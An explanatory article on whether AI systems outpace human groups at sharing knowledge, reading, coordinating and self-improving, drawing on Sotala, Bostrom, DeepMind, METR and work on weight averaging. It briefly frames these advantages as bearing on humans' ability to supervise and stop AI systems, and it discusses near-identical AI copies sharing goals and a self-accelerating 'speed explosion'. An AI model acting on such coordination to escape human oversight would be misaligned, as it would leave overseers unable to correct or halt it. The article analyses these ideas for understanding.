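# Speed and scale advantages of AI systems over human groups in sharing knowledge, recalling it and coordinating

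## What is being compared, and what limits a human group?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, so an operator can copy one, run thousands of copies at once, pause them for a week, and give each copy the data the others have gathered. Many writers infer that groups of AI systems will outdo groups of people at sharing knowledge, recalling it and coordinating, which means settling on compatible choices and dividing work so that the parts fit together. If they are right, the consequences go beyond productivity, because it is mostly groups of people who supervise AI systems, bargain over their use, and would have to stop them if something went wrong.

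### Some terms

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around a **model**, a neural network that a developer has trained on text and other data. The network is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called **weights** (or parameters). Training sets the weights, which hold what the model has learned. They stay fixed in ordinary use, so a conversation doesn't change them. Anyone with the file of weights, suitable hardware and standard software can run the model.

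An **instance** is one running copy of a model, with its own input and task. When a million people ask the same chatbot questions, they use a million instances that share one set of weights. An **agent** is an instance that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work towards a goal over many steps.

Models read and write text in **tokens**, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 90,000-word novel is roughly 120,000 tokens. The **context window** is the text a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents a user has supplied. Instances of the same model all start with the knowledge in its weights. Anything an instance comes across after that is in its own context window, and the others can't access it until someone builds a channel between them.

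### Three lists of advantages

Claims about these advantages predate today's chatbots. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys the advantages a mind running on a computer might have over a human one. It covers two hypothetical kinds of mind, human minds transferred into software ("uploads") and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program with roughly the breadth of human ability. Four of the advantages concern groups.

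- *Copyability.* A person takes two or three decades to become productive. A second copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it.
- *Perfect co-operation.* Copies could share one set of goals, and if their makers left out self-interest they would have no reason to cheat one another and no need to pay for policing.
- *Superior communication.* People misunderstand each other partly because the same word maps onto different concepts in different heads. Near-identical minds would mostly avoid this, and could also send far more at once.
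- *Transfer of skills.* If skills come in separable modules, one mind could master a skill and hand the module to the rest.

Sotala hedged nearly all of this. Every item except copying depends to some degree on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. Uploads would have human motives, so they might cooperate no better than people do now.

Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. Five concern hardware: the speed of the computing elements, the speed of signals between them, their number, storage capacity, and a mixed group that includes reliability and lifespan. The other five concern software. Programs are easy to edit and duplicate, and they can take on new modules. They can also share memories, provided, Bostrom says,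 that they store what they know in a common format. A billion copies might synchronise their databases, and each would then have whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, has since made much the same case for copies of today's models. The last software advantage is goal coordination. A "copy clan" of near-identical programs with a common goal would avoid the inefficiency that comes from members wanting different things.

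Microprocessors run at about two billion cycles a second and neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so people often repeat the ratio of ten million from the hardware half of that list. This ratio is a poor guide to how much faster an AI system works, because a brain runs billions of neurons in parallel and a large model needs billions of operations for every token.

The most recent list comes from Google DeepMind. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) name six advantages. Unlike the earlier writers, they could cite working systems, including models that take in several books within seconds. They also claim that all six advantages grow with computing power, so the gap between people and machines should widen.

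| | Sotala | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster serial processing | Faster elements, faster internal signals | Faster input and output, faster internal processing |
| Memory | More working memory from parallel hardware | Larger storage | Larger working memory, memorisation of much of the internet |
| Copying | Copyability | Duplicability | Lossless replication, memory state included |
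| Passing on what one has learned | Transfer of skills | Memory sharing | High-bandwidth sharing of experience |
| Common goals | Perfect co-operation | Goal coordination | No entry |

The bottom row deserves the most attention. Genewein and colleagues describe AI collectives with extreme internal cooperation as only one possibility, alongside another in which very diverse systems organise themselves through something like a market. Leaving shared goals off the list seems right, because copying and speed are properties of computers, while the claim that copies will share goals and act on them together is a prediction about behaviour that needs evidence from running systems.

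### Compared with whom?

Most entries in these lists compare a machine with a single human brain. Arguments about control or bargaining power need a comparison with organised groups, because a company, an army or a research field can already do far more than any of its members. Writers switch between these comparisons without saying so. At least three need to be kept separate: AI against one person, AI against an organised group with its rules, records and tools, and AI against an organised group that also uses AI.

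AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects some experiments, most of them from before 1960, that bear on how much higher a bar groups set than individuals. In one from 1932, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. On the two problems that nobody solved, the suggestions that groups rejected were mostly wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had objected. In a 1952 study of twenty-questions games, pairs and groups of four both beat individuals, but the groups of four did no better than the pairs. These experiments tested small groups on small puzzles. For large organisations, the plainer evidence is that no single person can do what a hospital does.

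Sotala discusses James Bach's argument that corporations, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than individuals, and that AGI would increase their power without changing its nature. Sotala answers that hiring gives an organisation more parallel capacity but no more serial speed, since a thousand employees do not think any one thought faster. He adds that an organisation cannot copy its members or merge what they know.

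DeepMind's definition of superintelligence compares AI with an organised group. Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) to mean one that outperforms large collectives of experts on virtually everything. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. For 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 person-years. An ASI would reliably beat the group, perhaps ten times faster or more.

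"Well-coordinated" means the best that such a group could hypothetically manage. This assumes away most of the problems real organisations have, so the standard is higher than any actual firm or field of that size. The 2010 date lowers the standard by excluding groups that use AI. Without a fixed date, the standard would keep rising as people got better tools, and a group with unlimited access to new technology could build an ASI first and let it do the work. Genewein and colleagues also considered and decided against a stricter definition, under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes no difference to the result.

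The relevant comparison depends on who is asking. A manager thinking of replacing one analyst can compare an AI system with one person. A government asking whether it could contain many hostile agents would have AI systems of its own, so it would learn little from a finding that agents outperform unaided officials.

### How fast one person reads, speaks and acts

Adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants to get this figure, which is well below the 300 that psychologists had long repeated. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. The eye partly limits reading speed, because it sees only seven or eight letters clearly at each stop and makes four or five stops a second. Speed-reading courses do not remove the limit, and Brysbaert cites a review which found that nobody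 reads above 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. At 238 words a minute, someone who read for 2,000 hours a year would finish a little over 300 books of 90,000 words.

Researchers prefer to measure speech in bits, because the amount of information in a word varies so much between languages. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and a syllable the listener could have guessed carries very little information. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) recorded 170 people reading short texts aloud in 17 languages, then multiplied syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. Vietnamese carries 8.0 bits a syllable and Basque 4.8, but speakers of the less dense languages talk faster, so the product is near 39 bits a second across the languages, with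 a standard deviation of about 5.

Ordinary conversation seems to carry less information per second. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how surprising each word was in a large set of recorded English conversations, given the previous 128 tokens, and arrived at 13 bits a second. The two results are compatible because Coupé and colleagues allowed only for the preceding syllable within a word, while a real listener can use the whole conversation. "Protein" is a rare word, for example, but it is unsurprising after a remark about eating more fish. The better the listener can predict, the lower the measured rate, so both figures depend on how much context is counted. Bergey and DeDeo say that theirs is an average for casual talk, not an upper limit on speech.

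The most quoted number is lower still. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the information rate of human behaviour as a whole at about 10 bits a second. Their standard example is a skilled typist at 120 words a minute. English text has only about one bit of information per character, because so much of it is predictable, which gives

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

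The rate changes little when the task doesn't depend on finger speed. The 2018 record holder in "speed cards" memorised the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 2 to the power of 226, so the rate was roughly 18 bits a second. The senses take in something like a billion bits a second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) describes the 10 bits as a measure of how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can remove per second, so small variations in how hard a typist hits a key don't count.

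*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports an objection to the figure by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They accept something like it for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, where they say most of a person's information processing takes place. The objection hardly matters for groups that share knowledge, since explaining, reading and deciding are deliberate. A more practical concern is that anyone comparing people with machines has to count bits in the same way for both. Zheng and Meister compare their 10 bits a second with a home internet connection of 100 megabits a second, but a connection's speed is measured in raw data, predictable or not. Stored in the usual way, at eight bits a character, the typist's output would be 80 bits a second.

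People speak too slowly to share most of what they know. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits. At 13 bits a second, a person talking nonstop would need more than two years to convey all of it, assuming it could be put into words.

### From one person to many

A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 possible channels of communication, one for each pair. Three people have 3 channels, ten have 45, and ten thousand have nearly 50 million. The number of channels therefore grows much faster than the number of people available to use them.

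Software engineers know the consequence as Brooks's law, from Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, identified two kinds of work that each new worker adds. One is training, which grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. The other is coordination, which grows with the number of pairs of parts if every part of the job must be separately coordinated with every other. In Brooks's example, three people have four months for a job of twelve person-months, and the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. The manager then adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, which uses three person-months that the original estimate didn't include, and someone must also redivide the job from three parts into five.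 At the end of the third month, more than seven person-months of work remain for five people with one month left, so the project is as late as if nobody had joined.

Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification. Cotton picking can be divided among workers who do not need to communicate, so twice as many pickers take half the time, but adding women does not shorten a pregnancy. How much extra workers of any kind help depends on the task. A new copy of a trained model may skip much of the training that a new person needs, but it still adds pairs that may have to communicate, and some steps must still be done in sequence.

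Dunbar's number is the best-known supposed limit on human group size, and the evidence for it is the weakest of those considered here. In *Coevolution of neocortical size, group size and language in humans* (1993), the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primate species with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, live in larger groups. Extending this relationship to humans gave a group size of about 150. The Swedish tax authority even reorganised its offices around the idea. In *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed* (2021), Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind repeated the analysis with newer data and several statistical methods. Their estimates ran from 16 to 109, with 95% confidence intervals as wide as 4 to 520, and they concluded that naming any one number is futile. Dunbar proposed another method in reply, but Lindenfors and Wartel report in *Why we dispute Dunbar's number*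 that applying it gave about 290.

Relationships take time to maintain, and people have limited time, but this doesn't imply a precise ceiling. Maclean's' *How socializing led proto-humans to develop language and culture* describes a group of 150 as people who can maintain stable relations without police or representative institutions, which most large groups have.

Mancur Olson's free-rider problem is different because it would remain even if everyone could communicate instantly. Sotala summarises Olson's 1965 argument. Some goods benefit every member of a group, including those who didn't help to pay. In a large group, one member's contribution makes almost no difference to whether the good is provided, so each member does better by leaving the cost to others, and a group of rational people can fail to get something they all want. Suppose a new law would be worth $100,000 to an industry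 of 1,000 equal firms, and lobbying for it costs $5,000. Each firm would gain $100, so none will pay for the campaign alone. If one firm had a tenth of the industry, it would gain $10,000 and might well pay the whole bill, while the others benefited without paying. This is why small groups, and groups with one dominant member, often organise better than large ones. It is also why shared goals matter so much in the lists of AI advantages, since Olson's problem would not arise among copies if they really had no separate interests.

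### How millions cooperate anyway

People run countries and research fields despite all these limits. Lindenfors and colleagues argue against Dunbar's number by pointing out that people build practices and social structures that make up for what their brains cannot do.

Writing removes the need to tell people things one by one. An engineer who explained a 10,000-word manual aloud to 10,000 colleagues, one at a time, would need about five working years. If the engineer writes the manual down, all the colleagues can read it on the same afternoon, or after the engineer has died, but each still needs 42 minutes to read it.

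Hierarchy reduces the number of channels a group needs. If everyone above the bottom level has ten direct subordinates, five levels hold 11,111 people, with 11,110 reporting lines instead of some 62 million possible channels between pairs, and no two people are more than eight steps apart. But each manager along the way passes on a summary, and people further along don't receive what it leaves out. Hierarchy also works only where someone can divide the job into parts that rarely depend on each other, which is Brooks's condition again.

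Markets coordinate people without even reporting lines. AI Impacts gives the old example of a pencil, which takes so many trades to make that no single person could practise them all. The graphite miners and the loggers don't need to know of each other, because each can learn enough from prices about what the others want. Law serves much of the purpose that goodwill serves in a village. Courts make it safer to deal with strangers, and taxes address Olson's problem directly by making the contribution compulsory.

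Even with these arrangements, Olson's own argument implies that small groups inside a large organisation will use it for their own purposes. Sotala counts this, along with efficiency that falls as the organisation grows, as perhaps the largest weakness of human organisations compared with digital minds. The arrangements are also slow. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large shop. An employee can step in as quickly as someone defending their own property, because managers set up the job, the procedure and the incentives beforehand, perhaps over months or years. If something happens that the procedure does not cover, the employee can still react within seconds, but any new thinking by the company has to go through meetings, memos and reporting lines, at the speed people read and talk.

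## How much faster do AI systems work than people?

A processor's clock ticks ten million times as fast as a neuron fires. If thought sped up by the same factor, a computer would do a year of a person's thinking in about three seconds.

In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom drew a more modest conclusion from the ratio. He wrote that because neurons are slow, the brain can't do much more than a hundred steps in sequence in under a second. It is therefore poor at computations that need long chains of steps, and it relies on doing a great many things at once.

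### From components to working systems

A single 2 GHz processor cycles ten million times as fast as a neuron fires at its peak rate of 200 times a second. But a brain has a little under 100 billion neurons. If they all fired at that rate, they would produce about 20 trillion firings a second, ten thousand times the processor's number of cycles. Neither ratio is very useful for comparing speed, because a firing and a clock cycle do different amounts of work.

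Counting the steps a working model must take in order gives a more useful comparison. A large model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 layers. To write one token, the computer runs through every layer, adds the token to the text, and starts again at the first layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 100 tokens a second therefore runs 10,000 layers a second, one after another, compared with Bostrom's figure of about a hundred steps a second for the brain. The units still don't match, because a layer is itself several operations, but this count reduces the estimated advantage from ten million times to something like a hundred.

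The processor's clock speed usually doesn't limit how fast a model runs. For every token, the hardware has to move weights from memory to the processors, and as models grow, moving data can take more time than calculating with it, according to Genewein and colleagues. If each token needs 100 gigabytes of weights and the memory delivers 10 terabytes a second, the model can write at most 100 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. Spreading the weights over more chips raises this limit until communication between the chips becomes the bottleneck.

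Commercial AI services typically generate between several tens and a few hundred tokens a second for each user. At 100 tokens, or 75 words, a second, a model writes 4,500 words a minute, nearly 40 times as fast as a skilled typist. Models read much faster than they write because they can process many tokens of a text at once but must generate their answers one token at a time. If "several books within seconds" means two novels in ten seconds, a model reads a novel in five seconds, about 4,500 times as fast as the average adult, who takes more than six hours.

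These rates somewhat overstate the models' speed advantage. Recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and 30,000 tokens of reasoning take five minutes at 100 tokens a second, while an expert may already know the answer.

### Faster work and more work at once

An operator can speed up an AI system's work by making each step finish sooner or by running more steps in parallel, which Genewein and colleagues call depth and breadth respectively. A thousand instances can read a thousand court judgments in the time one instance takes to read a single judgment, but they can't finish a proof a thousand times sooner if every line depends on the line before.

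Running many instances of a model at once costs less than speeding up a single instance, because once the hardware has fetched the weights, it can use them to compute the next token for many instances together. Sotala observed in 2012 that gains in computing power were coming increasingly from parallel hardware. He warned that a future computer might therefore have far more power than a brain without being much faster at tasks that are hard to divide, though it might follow more trains of thought at once. Small gains in serial speed still add up. In Sotala's example, a mind that runs 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking every year.

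The standard way to work out what parallel hardware is worth is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If a fraction f of a program can be divided among n processors, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

If the original running time is 1, the part that doesn't divide still takes 1 − f and the rest takes f/n. The speedup is the original time divided by the new total.

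The formula also applies to a project in which AI does some of the work and the rest goes on as before. If f is the share of the original time that the AI's part took, and n is how many times faster that part now runs, the whole project runs 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster. When 90% of the work runs 100 times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9 times. A ten-month project would take just over a month, because nine months of work shrink to less than three days and the remaining work still takes a month.

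| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

If an AI system speeds up 90% of a job, doing that part 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times faster barely shortens the whole job. Doing 99% of the job ten times faster saves as much time as doing 90% of it 100 times faster. Past a certain point, then, the share of the job a model can take over matters much more than how fast it runs.

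Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but often it doesn't. Sotala cites John Gustafson's 1988 reply that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems, and that the growth is mostly in the divisible part of the work. For example, historians at Notre-Dame in Paris trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 pages of the cathedral's medieval records, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times. The project's leader, Julie Claustre, said that doing it by hand would have taken several decades. Nobody was going to spend that long on it, so the AI system made the project possible.

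### What stays slow

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. If nobody can simulate an experiment precisely enough, somebody has to run it in real time. They give the weather, living organisms, economies and societies as examples. A medical trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years takes five years. Large simulations also take time, though less on faster computers. Manufacturing is slow because moving and shaping matter takes time and energy, and chemical reactions can only go so fast.

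Purely digital work can involve long waits too. If an agent has to run a two-hour test after each change to a program, and each change depends on the last result, it can make at most twelve changes a day. More instances could try other changes in the meantime, but each would also wait two hours for its result. Waiting for people can also slow the work. A model can draft a contract in a minute, but the other side's lawyer may take days to review it.

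AI systems might spend less time on experiments by choosing them better and so needing fewer. Genewein and colleagues also expect that running many AI researchers in parallel would make up for much of the delay. They cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, whereas an operator could start 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers off other work. But they add that this increases only the amount of thinking, and that the artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

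### Three cases from 2026

News reports about fast AI tend to give the machine's time exactly and the human time vaguely, if at all.

Carter Church, an engineer at a security firm, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. The letter gives the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) adds that the model worked from one blurry scan and did both the transcription and the codebreaking, which are normally jobs for different specialists.

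AFP's estimate that the job could have taken weeks without digital tools is a better measure of human speed than the 217 years. According to Church, many such ciphers sit unattended because historians have more important problems to solve. If the job had taken three 40-hour weeks, the model would be 20 times faster, though a codebreaker with ordinary software would presumably narrow the gap. Checking the result took more calendar time than decoding it, as Church spent some evenings going over it before he asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it.

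The second case concerns the origin of "seeds", the numbers on which widely used American standards for digital signatures rest. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied them without saying where they came from. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had produced them by scrambling a joke sentence about himself and a colleague. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer, which went unclaimed for three years. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke sentence, and Claude solved it in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value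 from the clock. Valsorda reproduced the result with his own program, as he reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

Most of the 50,000-fold difference between the model's half hour and the bounty's three years doesn't come from speed. The time a bounty stands open is a poor measure of the hours people worked on it, and the searchers had followed a false recollection. The generator's starting values date from 1997 and 1998, two years that contain about 63 million seconds, and an ordinary computer can test that many candidates quickly, whoever wrote the program. Someone who had doubted the story about the sentence might have needed a day or two. The case does show that a model without the clue that misled the experts could find what they had missed.

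The third and largest case, cited by Genewein and colleagues, is Sumner's port of Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to another, Rust. It covered 500,000 lines of code and took under two weeks. As a rough human comparison, if a programmer can translate and check 500 lines a day, one person would need 1,000 working days, or about four years. A hundred people would need two working weeks if they never held each other up. A port is unusually easy to divide among many workers, because the old program already settles what each part of the new one should do. Designing Bun in the first place would have been harder to divide.

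### Why a time horizon is not a speed

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes "time horizons" for leading models, and people often cite these as if they measured speed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. In the original study, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed experts on mostly software tasks and had models attempt the same ones.

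A time horizon measures task length by how long a human expert would take, so it doesn't show how fast a model works. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Its horizon would be the same whether it finished a task of that length in five minutes or two days. METR's earlier plot showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that should take people far longer, and found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

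The horizon still affects how fast work gets done, because it partly determines how much of a job people can hand over. Suppose a task takes an expert 30 hours, a model attempts it in one hour, and the expert needs three hours to check the result. If the model fails half the time and the expert then starts from scratch, the task takes 1 + 3 + 15 = 19 hours on average, about 1.6 times faster than without the model. At a 99% success rate, the average falls to 4.3 hours, about seven times faster. An instant model that still failed half the time would only reduce the average from 19 hours to 18.

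Nobody yet knows the 99% horizons. METR (2026) estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. METR also notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most human work that lasts for months involves other people.

The same proportional increase in the time people need for a task can add different amounts of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

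How far the horizons carry over to ordinary work is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use models. At 80% success, the horizons predicted from the models' benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. METR's new tests of judgement also suggest that benchmarks overstate how well models do in ordinary work. In one test, METR's staff scored evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The f in Amdahl's law is probably much lower in a real organisation than the benchmarks suggest, though it is rising.

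### The speed explosion

All of this concerns machines at a given speed. The boldest argument is that the speed would feed on itself. Sotala traces this "speed explosion" to Ray Solomonoff (1985), Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) and David Chalmers (2010). Digital researchers design a faster computer, move onto it, and design the next one sooner. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third six months, and so on:

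2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

On paper, speed becomes infinite within four years.

Sotala adds that the process would stop at some bottleneck, such as the time it takes to build the computers, and even a modest delay changes the result a great deal. If the first two years consist of 18 months of research and 6 months of construction, and only the research speeds up, the doublings take 24 months, 15, 10.5, 8.25 and so on, and never less than 6. Ten doublings then take eight years, compared with just under four if construction sped up too. That is still a thousandfold gain, but from then on speed doubles about twice a year and never becomes infinite. Six months is also a low estimate for construction, since a new chip factory takes years to build.

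Genewein and colleagues also note that AI systems may propose new physical laws or chip designs at digital speed, but somebody has to test them in the real world, which ties self-improvement through hardware to the pace of physical experiments. AI researchers working 100 times faster than people would have the equivalent of 50 years to think during each six-month wait for results. They could use that time to improve the design or simulate what they can, but nobody knows how much that would help.

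In one version of the argument, AI systems improve AI software on existing computers, so no new factories are needed. Experiments are the bottleneck there too, because researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and training takes computing time. The best evidence on this version is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck so far that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR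 found most informative.

A twofold speedup is far smaller than a factor of ten million, or even the factor of roughly 40 by which a model outpaces a typist, but it is more than some economists expected. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that it rules out the strongest bottleneck views, which hold that extra research labour would achieve little without extra computing power. He thinks it more likely that the shortage of computing power starts to limit progress somewhat later, but we can't infer when from a twofold speedup.

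## Can AI systems pass on what they learn to one another?

Reading fast helps a group share knowledge, but every member still has to read. Copies of an AI model could in principle share knowledge without reading, because what a model has learned is stored as a long list of numbers that one copy can send to another.

### Hinton's argument

No two brains have the same wiring, so a teacher can't copy the strengths of their neural connections into a pupil. The teacher has to explain or demonstrate, and the pupil has to practise until they can do roughly the same thing, which Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls "a slow and painful process". But thousands of identical copies of an AI model can each study different data, work out how their weights should change, and average the changes, so that every copy benefits from all the data. Hinton thinks this is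 why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Operators can copy and average weights across ordinary computers because the chips behave identically, but making them do so takes energy. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Hinton describes an alternative that would use far less, which he calls **mortal computation**. An analogue chip can multiply numbers with very little energy by treating them as voltages and conductances, but no two such chips behave exactly alike. A network could learn to exploit the quirks of its own chip, and might then run a trillion weights on a few watts. Those weights would be useless on any other chip, so the knowledge would be lost when the chip failed, much as a person's is lost at death.

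The averaging itself is simple. During training, the computer works out a gradient for each weight: how quickly the model's error on the data would rise if that weight went up. It then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. With k copies, the step is

w_new = w − (learning rate) × (1/k) × (sum of the k gradients).

Suppose a weight is 0.50, the learning rate is 0.1, and two copies compute gradients of 2 and −1. The average gradient is 0.5, so both copies change the weight to 0.45. If all the copies start from the same weights and train on equal amounts of data, the result is exactly the same as if one copy had trained on all the data. But with k copies, each gradient counts for only 1/k of the average. If important information appears in only one copy's data out of a thousand, the other 999 gradients can easily outweigh that copy's gradient.

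Hinton's argument is about training, during which the copies run on different chips in a data centre and do no work for anyone until the run is over. Bostrom's billion copies instead learn from their work and share the results every hour, which is much harder to arrange.

### How large is the advantage?

Composer 2.5, a model from the coding-software company Cursor, has 1.04 trillion weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If each weight takes 16 bits, a trillion weights make a file of 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 400 gigabits a second can move the file in 40 seconds. Sending it at 39 bits a second, the rate of speech, would take about 13,000 years.

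The ratio between the two times is ten billion to one, but it greatly overstates how much better copies are at sharing what they learn. The receiving copy already has nearly all of those bits, so the sender only has to transmit the changes, and can do so at low precision. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites that jointly trained one model over long fibre links. On a small task, sending five bits per weight left the final error about 0.4% higher than with a perfect link. Early in the training of a language model with 70 million weights, even one bit per weight did no measurable harm. These are small models, and nobody has measured what a large one needs late in training. At five bits per weight, the trillion-weight update would take 12.5 seconds to send.

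Even a compressed update is far larger than what the copy has learned. Suppose a copy spends a day on a job and takes in 200,000 tokens, including its own reasoning. That is about 150,000 words, or roughly six million bits of ordinary text. Everything the copy learned that day comes from that text combined with what it already knew. The full set of weights is more than two million times as large as the text.

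Another copy could read the whole record in about eight seconds, at the rate worked out earlier for novels, while a person would need ten and a half hours. That is still an enormous advantage, but it comes from reading speed, not from sending weights. The advantage is often smaller because the day's lesson can be short. One engineer can tell another in five seconds that a test fails because the server's clock is an hour slow.

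Sending a network's weights can pass on skills that are hard to put into words. A radiologist can't fully explain how they recognise a tumour, and a trainee has to look at thousands of scans to learn to do it. A copy of a trained network has the skill at once, without anyone having to explain it.

### The routes in use

Developers have at least six ways to pass on what a model has learned.

| Route | What it needs | What it loses |
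|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | The file and suitable hardware | Anything the recipient had learned separately |
| Averaging during training | Copies with the same structure and starting point | Lessons that few copies came across |
| Merging trained models | Models that share a base and haven't drifted far | Often some of each model's skill |
| Distillation | Many answers from the teacher, and a training run | Whatever the questions didn't bring out |
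| Shared notes | Room in the context window | Skills that are hard to describe |
| Latent communication | The same model, or a trained converter | Whatever the converter can't carry over |

**Copying** a model's weights transfers the most knowledge for the least effort. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published, so Composer 2.5 started with everything Moonshot's training had produced. But copying replaces what the receiving model had learned instead of adding to it. If one copy of a model has learned law and another medicine, overwriting the second's weights with the first's erases what the second had learned about medicine.

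Adapters avoid this problem for small changes. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a model without changing the original weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from early 2026, compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook and says it takes about as much memory as a short phone video. Adapters are the closest thing today to the skill modules that Sotala imagined in 2012, but they work only with the model they were made for and can't produce large changes in skill.

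Basic averaging requires copies of a model to exchange gradients after every step, so developers normally keep them in one data centre. DiLoCo relaxes this requirement by letting each copy train alone for a number of steps. The system then averages the changes in the copies' weights and uses the result like a gradient. It also carries over part of the previous changes, which works better than taking the mean of the weights.

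Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, divided a model's weights into 24 fragments and exchanged one fragment at each step. A central program merged whatever had arrived without waiting for slow or broken machines. Eight groups of chips trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for standard training, and the method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. It also performed about as well as standard training at 9 billion weights. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that often failed, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for the standard method.

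The copies don't all have to send what they learn to one place. *NoLoCo* (2025) averages the copies within small subgroups and adds a correction that stops the groups from drifting apart. It converged up to 4% faster than DiLoCo with models of up to 6.8 billion weights.

Hinton's picture also requires averaging to work when copies have learned different things, and it seems to. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that performance does not fall when copies train on data with different underlying distributions. Earlier researchers mostly checked how well the models predicted text. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports communication savings of up to 500 times, but notes that few had tested such models on practical tasks after further training. Douillard and colleagues have since reported that their method does not harm later training.

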